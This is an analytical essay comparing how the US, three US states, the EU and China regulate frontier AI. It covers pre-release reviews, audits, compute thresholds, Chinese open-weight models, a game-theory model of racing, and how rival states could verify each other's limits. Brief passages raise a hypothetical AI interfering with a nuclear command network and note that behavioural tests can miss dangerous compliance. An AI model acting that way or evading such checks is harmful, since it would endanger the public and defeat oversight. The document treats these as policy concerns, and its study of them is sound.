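Illinois added the third law on 6 July 2026. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), it is the only US law that requires independent third-party audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audit requirement fills a gap in the other two laws. Without audits, California could punish a company for ignoring its published safety plan only if someone found out. California's legislature passed a bill with compulsory audits in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left the audits out.

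The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Its allies in Congress put a ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the December order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

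Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise on 4 June 2026. Their draft Great American AI Act would set national rules similar to those of the three states. Developers would report their safety measures and any incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, which would license independent organisations to audit the developers. In return, the act would temporarily override some state AI laws. By the end of September, Duball wrote, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

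### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Companies have further duties for the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

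A rough formula shows which models that covers. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just over the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of California's. The EU's rules therefore cover many models that California's do not.

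The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to act after release by demanding documents, testing the model itself, ordering the company to withdraw it, and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with revenue of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

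In its 2026 retreat, the EU delayed most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, but kept the duties on frontier models in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Officials said the technical standards weren't ready and that European firms needed simpler rules.

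### China's two kinds of control

China reviews public AI services before they launch, mainly to check the content they produce. Under measures in force since August 2023, the provider of any generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test the model with their own questions before the central office decides. The filing works as a licence, because a company that launches without it risks an order to close the service. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services.

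A published technical standard lists 31 risks that companies have to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The list also covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

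Nothing on that list concerns helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company, the kinds of danger that worry policymakers in Washington and Brussels. A model that is highly skilled at hacking could therefore pass the pre-release review, and one with no dangerous abilities could fail it because of its answers about the Communist Party.

China addresses those dangers mainly through guidance. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Trump, the national standards committee TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Wagner and Lindblad, also reported that month that the internet regulator had warned about loss of control over AI and about its use in biology. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive AI risk control system set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls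 for AI risk control system* (2026).

On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed part of this agenda. China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that their guidance calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system to keep AI safe and controllable. The guidance also calls for wider use of AI in industry and faster breakthroughs in key technologies. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : la Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations* (2026) describes AI safety as only one part of a broad set of economic guidelines. Guidance from the top of the Party usually leads ministries to write rules, but it doesn't itself specify which tests a developer should run.

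Binding Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities may take a while. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers an earlier version of the TC260 framework, observed that the regulator had kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework rather than rushing to pass new binding laws after its rules on generative AI. Enforcement has followed the older priorities. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to industry-specific rules and the requirement to label AI-generated content.

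### Are American rules moving toward the European model?

George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that the state laws and the draft federal act are bringing American rules closer to the EU's AI Act. The AI Act follows the usual pattern of product-safety law. It defines the product and the firms responsible for it, requires a check against safety requirements before sale, and makes firms report serious incidents. The draft Great American AI Act would do much the same for frontier models. It would be stricter on one point, requiring an outside assessment where the EU lets a manufacturer declare that its own product complies.

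That comparison mixes two parts of the European law. Companies make such declarations for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, while frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The centre concedes that those rules don't fit the product-safety pattern well. But they resemble the American state laws. California and the EU both require developers to assess catastrophic risks, document how they handle them and report incidents. A company that has written a safety plan for the EU can reuse much of it in California, which makes the California law cheaper to comply with.

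The regimes are less alike when a regulator thinks a developer's plan is inadequate. California lets each developer write its own plan and can punish developers that break their promises or mislead the public. This is closer to investor disclosure law than to product safety law, which would set a minimum standard. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to improve measures that the Commission considers inadequate.

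Federal policy also provides strong evidence against the claim. The draft act has not become law, Trump opposes legislation, and the September accord relies on promises. The federal government has worked harder to weaken state rules than to copy them. Meanwhile, the EU has delayed the part of the AI Act that most resembles product-safety law, so the United States would be moving toward a model that the EU itself has not fully applied.

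The claim is roughly right for three large states but so far wrong for the country as a whole. It could become true nationally without an act of Congress if developers follow the Illinois rules everywhere, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects. That would be a Brussels effect within the United States. The six companies have already promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but the Illinois law may not be the reason, and auditors hired under the accord may not meet the law's requirements.

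### Is Washington moving toward Chinese release control?

The June order made this comparison somewhat stronger. Officials in both countries can now examine a model before the public can use it, and security agencies have considerable influence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the American review "voluntary in form" but stressed the extensive procedures it creates, including classified tests and a review window managed by the government.

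A company may also find it hard to refuse a government that is both its regulator and a large customer. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the label that March.

But having access to a model before release is very different from controlling whether it is released. A Chinese company can't legally offer a chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts its filing. An American developer can refuse the review, or complete it and ignore the government's concerns, and still release the model the next day. The American review period also lasts 30 days at most.

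The two governments also review models for different things. Washington tests whether a model can break into computers, while Beijing mainly checks whether its answers are politically acceptable. The American government has some interest in content too, since Trump signed an order in July 2025 requiring federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models. But that order covers only government purchases, and a public chatbot can criticise the president as much as its developer allows.

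Safeguards are the weakest part of the American case. The June order creates no rights enforceable in court, and nobody outside the process can check whether the government treats small and large developers alike. China has published more about its political test than the United States has about its hacking test. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking test could help developers train models to pass it or show attackers what to look for. Those risks don't explain why the unclassified framework is also secret.

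The ban on compulsory licensing is also less firm than some summaries suggest. The order says only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, so a later order or an act of Congress still could. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order as prohibiting such a requirement. Washington has taken a step that a licensing system would need, but its next move, the accord on private auditors, went in a different direction.

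### Chinese open-weight models

A pre-release review matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and change the model, and the developer can't undo the release. Several leading Chinese companies publish their weights, while the most capable American models are available only through their developers' services.

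On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these Chinese models. The Record's article, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among these companies. The report found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. It called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. It recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

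This is the argument against Huawei applied to software, including the warning about the cost of removal. The danger is somewhat different, though, because Huawei keeps updating its base stations, whereas an American company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without further contact with the Chinese developer. The weights could still contain hidden flaws that are difficult to find. The recommendations have no legal force yet. If Congress adopted them, they would exclude a rival's products without setting any safety standard that American models would also have to meet.

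The Chinese developer Moonshot had meanwhile reduced one of the dangers that American officials test for. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still 48 points above the previous model's score of 33%.

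Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers or Chinese officials, though no known Chinese rule required the change. Filtering the training data suits an open model because users can easily remove refusals added at the end of training, while missing knowledge takes more work to restore. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and suitable data can try to restore that knowledge.

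Moonshot's decision is a small piece of evidence that companies' practices can become more alike before laws do. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its abilities, and Wagner and Lindblad noted in their newsletter that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had a staged release. But the companies made these choices themselves, and each could choose differently for its next model.

### Where the regimes stand

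The regimes have converged most in their goals. American and Chinese officials now both treat powerful AI as a security problem in its own right, as the EU did in its 2024 law. A shared problem explains this better than imitation does, since models became much better at hacking and governments reacted within months of one another. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter reported in August 2026 that the risk indices in one regular survey of frontier models had risen severalfold.

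Competition has affected strictness more clearly, and seems to have reduced it. American developers lobbied for a shorter review, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly to help European firms. US federal oversight is stricter than in early 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, but looser than in 2024, when that order still required agencies to make reporting compulsory.

The table describes each regime in early December 2026. It separates the federal government from the three states because they are moving in different directions.

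| | US federal government | California, New York, Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Stay ahead in AI; protect against AI-enabled hacking | Prevent catastrophic harm; inform the public | Protect health, safety and rights within a single market | Keep political control; spread AI through industry; increasingly, prevent loss of control and misuse |
| What brings a model under the rules | Hacking ability, above a classified threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁵ training operations, for the strictest duties | A public service that can influence opinion |
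| Main instruments | Voluntary pre-release review; voluntary audits | Published safety plans and incident reports; compulsory audits in Illinois | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports; the Commission can test models | Security assessment and filing before launch; content labels; guidance on dangerous capabilities |
| Can the authorities block a release? | No | No | Not in advance, but they can order a withdrawal | Yes |
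| Strictness | Up to 30 days of access; no penalty for refusing | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Strict on political content, loose so far on dangerous capabilities |
| Safeguards | No ban on release to appeal against; secret tests and an unpublished framework | Public laws; penalties go through the courts | Public law; appeal to the EU's courts | Published content standard; no independent court to overturn a refusal |
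| Change since early 2025 | From no review to a voluntary one | From no frontier AI laws to three | Frontier duties now in force; high-risk duties postponed | More official attention to dangerous capabilities, but few binding rules |

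## Which lessons from past technologies carry over to frontier AI?

Rival states adopted a common design for 5G, but their wiretapping rules remained very different. Six conditions help explain why some earlier regimes converged and others didn't, and no past technology matches frontier AI on all six.

| Condition | Closest past case | Why it is close | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate versions | Encryption software in the 1990s | Firms could sell one version everywhere or a different one abroad | An AI developer can change a model's answers in one country from its own servers |
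| Ability of firms to move | Encryption firms that moved work to Switzerland | Customers can buy from abroad | Frontier developers need huge data centres, and Washington controls exports of the best chips |
| Need to interoperate | GM crops | Each country can use its own products | Customs officers can stop a shipload of maize but not a download |
| Agreement on the harm | Recombinant DNA | Experts want precautions before anyone has measured the danger | Evidence soon reassured the biologists, while AI models keep getting more capable |
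| An international body able to harmonise | The Internet Governance Forum | States can talk there, but it can't bind them | ICANN was already running the internet's names and addresses |
| Ability to verify compliance | Gene-edited crops | The finished product may not show how its maker produced it | Large data centres are hard to hide |

The cost of making separate versions of a model for different markets helps predict which AI rules will spread. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer wants to use one core model everywhere, but it can cheaply add a filter or withhold a feature in one country. Rules about training and testing should therefore spread more easily than rules about a model's outputs.

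Frontier AI lacks the network effects that kept rivals on a common internet. An American chatbot works just as well if China uses a different one, so a government gives up little by setting its own rules. AI agents from different companies increasingly exchange data through common protocols, but those protocols don't determine safety rules, just as the shared 5G standard didn't determine who could build a network.

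Agreement on the potential harm from AI has grown. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, American and Chinese security experts described a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders about keeping AI under human control. But the biologists of 1975 largely shaped their own rules, whereas competing companies and governments control frontier AI.

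The UN created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can bind states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four kinds of institution that others have proposed, including a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a joint research project like CERN. If talks on such a body fail, each government keeps its own rules.

### Does racing weaken safety?

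*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

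Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and there the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, or *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

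If the formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses *s* = ½, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off if both took full precautions, as in the race to the bottom between lax and strict states.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for four versions of the race.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
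|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, with enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same as the first row, with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| The same as the first row, with µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk falls when teams feel less enmity and when skill matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher µ). Having fewer teams usually helps too. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and the leader takes more risks to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close.

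The model assumes that finishing first matters enormously, but Kyle Chan disputed this for China in written testimony to a House committee. He argued that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry, health care and government rather than build artificial general intelligence, and that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more. If that is right, China would lose less by coming second than the model assumes. But Washington may still race because of what it believes about Beijing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) recounts that Vice President JD Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, wondered whether China would pause too. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should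 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. This objection holds for faults that customers notice. A bank won't buy a model that ignores instructions, but it has less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

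Finally, the teams in the model have no regulator. A government could require every developer on its territory to take the same precautions, which would remove much of the domestic race but leave the race between countries. Armstrong and colleagues also note that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in a race.

The past cases support a more limited version of the argument, in which racing probably weakens and delays safety rules without preventing them. Biologists cited foreign competition to get containment rules relaxed, but decades of environmental data showed no clear race to the bottom. In AI, worries about competitiveness have softened some rules, yet American federal oversight is still stricter than in early 2025.

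### Does market access spread strict rules?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They expected parts of the Act to spread beyond the EU because the EU has a large market, strict rules and capable regulators. They also expected demand for some AI products to persist despite higher costs. Some firms would find separate versions expensive, they argued, because they might have to split a product early in development and then maintain two sets of technology.

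| Prediction in 2022 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms will sell some EU-compliant "high-risk" products abroad, such as medical devices and software for managing workers | Too early to test, since the EU has postponed most of these rules |
| General-purpose models may also come under EU rules and spread them | The EU added such rules, and most large American developers signed its code of practice, but Meta refused |
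| Other countries will adopt laws inspired by the EU | Mixed: South Korea's law on "high-impact" AI took effect in January 2026, but Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| China is more likely than the United States to copy the EU | Wrong for frontier AI so far, since three American states have laws closer to the EU's than China's are |
| The United States is unlikely to be stricter than the EU | Right for federal law, but Illinois requires independent audits that the AI Act does not |

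Some European rules are more likely than others to affect what developers offer elsewhere. If a developer spends €20 million testing a model for the European Commission, offering the same model to Americans adds nothing to that cost, so the developer has a strong reason to use the tested model everywhere. But if a rule restricts a feature, the developer can remove the feature in Europe and keep it elsewhere.

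The assumption that firms will stay in the EU market is weaker for new features. In 2024 Meta withheld some image-processing Llama models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. Apple delayed its iPhone AI features there until 2025 and blamed an EU competition law. Both companies kept selling their main products in Europe, so they could avoid a rule for a while without losing the market.

European and American state laws respond to the same models, so their resemblance isn't proof of EU influence. Siegmann and Anderljung also raised the possibility of a "California Effect", in which California's AI rules influence federal ones. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its frontier AI law will matter in the rest of the United States and abroad. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, which gives it an advantage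 over Brussels.

Market access can therefore spread testing and documentation, but it spreads legal rights less well. A company may run the same tests for everyone but give the full results only to the Commission, and someone in a country without a similar law can't demand them.

### Does rivalry lead to unchecked state control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the race with China would lead to some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and considered this necessary. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, replied that centralising development would put too much power in too few hands. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that US federal policy has already moved closer to China's model, mainly in the name of winning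 the race. Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the CERRE project, though CERRE holds only the paper's author responsible for its contents.

Much of the argument's premise is correct, since the US government treats frontier AI as a security matter and reviews it largely in secret. The inference that the government therefore controls frontier AI is much weaker, because the review is still voluntary and courts and state legislatures have set some limits on federal power.

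CERRE also warns that a few large firms, though easier for a government to monitor, have more bargaining power and may capture the officials who watch them. Secret dealings between the government and developers would then weaken oversight instead of making it too strong.

In the four earlier cases, rivalry led democracies to act against foreign firms more than to control their own. Nuclear technology is a counterexample. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing the materials for nuclear weapons and made much of the related information secret as soon as anyone created it. If officials came to see frontier AI as mainly a weapon, the nuclear case might be a better guide than encryption or telecoms. That is less likely because companies and the public already depend on AI in a way that nobody depended on uranium in 1946.

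### What could rivals verify?

The United States and China have begun to agree on narrow rules. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The American proposal for the alert system left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

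According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. That same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

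An incident alert needs little verification, because a government can investigate a warning before acting on it. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is much harder to check, since a military could change the software after inspectors leave. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals like these into concrete claims that another country can check. For example, inspectors could test the claim that no data centre has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train one model, whereas "our AI is safe" is too vague to test.

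Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification. The oversight-based approach relies on people and institutions to examine what a developer does. The proof-based approach uses technical evidence, such as a cryptographic proof, and the infrastructure-based approach uses the computing equipment itself. They stress that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

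Cryptography could ease the conflict between checking on a rival and keeping secrets. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. A developer might prove that its training records add up to less than 10²⁶ operations while keeping the records secret. Secrecy has another benefit in the race model, where information about a rival's capability can increase the danger. Governments would therefore do better to verify each other's precautions than to reveal exactly how far ahead they are.

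Large computing sites are easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues from a single analysis that detection is possible for a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that site could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Inspectors would have time to find it, but a site half that size could reach the same total in less than two years if it stayed hidden. The paper doesn't explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after they detected a violation.

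Arms control shows that such checks can work between enemies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes states that declared their weapons and checked each other's declarations with satellites and inspections. It reports no known major failure in the strongest systems of this kind. But undetected failures wouldn't appear in that record, and detection doesn't guarantee compliance. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

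Shared rules don't require shared institutions either. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on an online forum, points out that IAEA inspectors work in China even though its nuclear regulators sit within ministries led by the Communist Party. The inspectors need access and reliable measurements more than they need an independent Chinese regulator. A shared limit on training would require similar access to data centres, but neither side would have to change its courts or its rules on speech.

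Claims about a model's behaviour are harder to share. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that testing how a model behaves isn't enough to support the claims regulators want to make. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still comply with a request nobody tried. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for rigorous tests before release and records that others can check afterwards. The two countries could therefore adopt similar tests well before they could trust each other's results.

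Sceptics doubt China's intentions more than the technology. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure through export controls. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues instead that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes wouldn't need trust. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a more modest course, "AI safety in parallel". This course seems the most realistic for now, because a country can adopt safety measures it would want anyway without relying on a rival's promise. McGuire's objection is much stronger against limits that require one side to give up its lead, since those do rely on such a promise.

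Rivals can probably share a rule when both fear the same harm and outsiders can check something specific without revealing too much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far more ambitious agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence. They acknowledge that verification might leak secrets and that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian control. A shared rule therefore needs to limit the governments that enforce it as well as developers.

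### Safeguards worth copying

Publication makes other safeguards possible. Campaigners could challenge the EU's data retention rules in court because the rules were public, whereas Poland's hacking was secret. Reviewers of AI systems could publish their thresholds, procedures and number of cases while keeping the test questions secret. Publication isn't enough on its own. China publishes its content standard, but companies there have no independent court in which to contest a refusal.

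Wiretapping shows that a judge's approval isn't enough if, as in Russia, the company never sees the order and so can't refuse an invalid one. A government that wants to access an unreleased model or delay its release should therefore have to give the developer a written order, which the developer can challenge in court. The judge must also be able to see the secret evidence, or the hearing will be a formality.

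Expiry dates help when a rule rests on uncertain evidence. The NIH first relaxed its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA in December 1978, and relaxed them further in later years as biologists learned more. Keeping the original rules would have delayed harmless work. But France renewed its emergency power to retain data so often that it became close to routine. A government power over AI should therefore end unless a legislature or court renews it on fresh evidence, and the agency that uses the power shouldn't make that decision alone.

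Deadlines can also make a review meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory federal testing under which developers could release a model if the testers didn't finish in time. An understaffed agency would then let through models it had barely examined. A better rule could allow one short extension, with published reasons and a right to appeal.

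Limits on a tool's purpose matter because governments and courts find new uses for existing tools, as when an English court ordered BT to use its child abuse filter against piracy. The American law on TikTok is harder to repurpose because it names the countries it covers. A law on frontier AI could list the dangers that officials may test for, such as hacking and biological weapons, and forbid them to use their access to judge a model's politics. The list would need regular updates, but holding a public vote on each addition is safer than giving officials a general power to review anything "harmful".

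### Where the analogy breaks down

Four technologies are a small and selective sample. Each has a long public record of conflict, so the sample leaves out disputes that governments settled quietly and technologies they kept secret. The nuclear case alone would considerably strengthen the argument about state control.

The cases aren't fully independent either. The internet, encryption and telecoms involve many of the same governments and companies, and Snowden's disclosures affected all three. If a pattern had an even chance of appearing in any case by luck, it would appear in all of four independent cases one time in 16. If three of the four share a cause and so count as one, it would appear in all four one time in four, so finding it there would be much weaker evidence that the pattern isn't luck.

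Frontier AI also has unusually few developers, and a handful of companies can agree on a practice much faster than thousands of farmers or website owners can. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. But one company's refusal can also undo such an agreement, and averages across many firms are of little use in predicting what a particular chief executive will do.

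Past experience with licences is less useful for AI models whose weights can be downloaded. A regulator can withdraw a GM seed from sale or order an operator to replace a base station, but it can't recall a model from every computer that holds a copy. Encryption software is the nearest precedent, since people could also copy it across borders. The comparison is imperfect because strong encryption mostly protects its users, while someone with a capable model could use it to attack others. Review before release matters more for such models because mistakes are harder to correct.

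Speed may be the largest difference between frontier AI and past technologies. The EU took eight years to replace its court's ruling on gene-edited plants with a new law. Moonshot's score on one hacking test more than doubled from one model to the next. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting them. If an AI law took that long to define its terms, developers would have replaced the models it was written for before it began to work.
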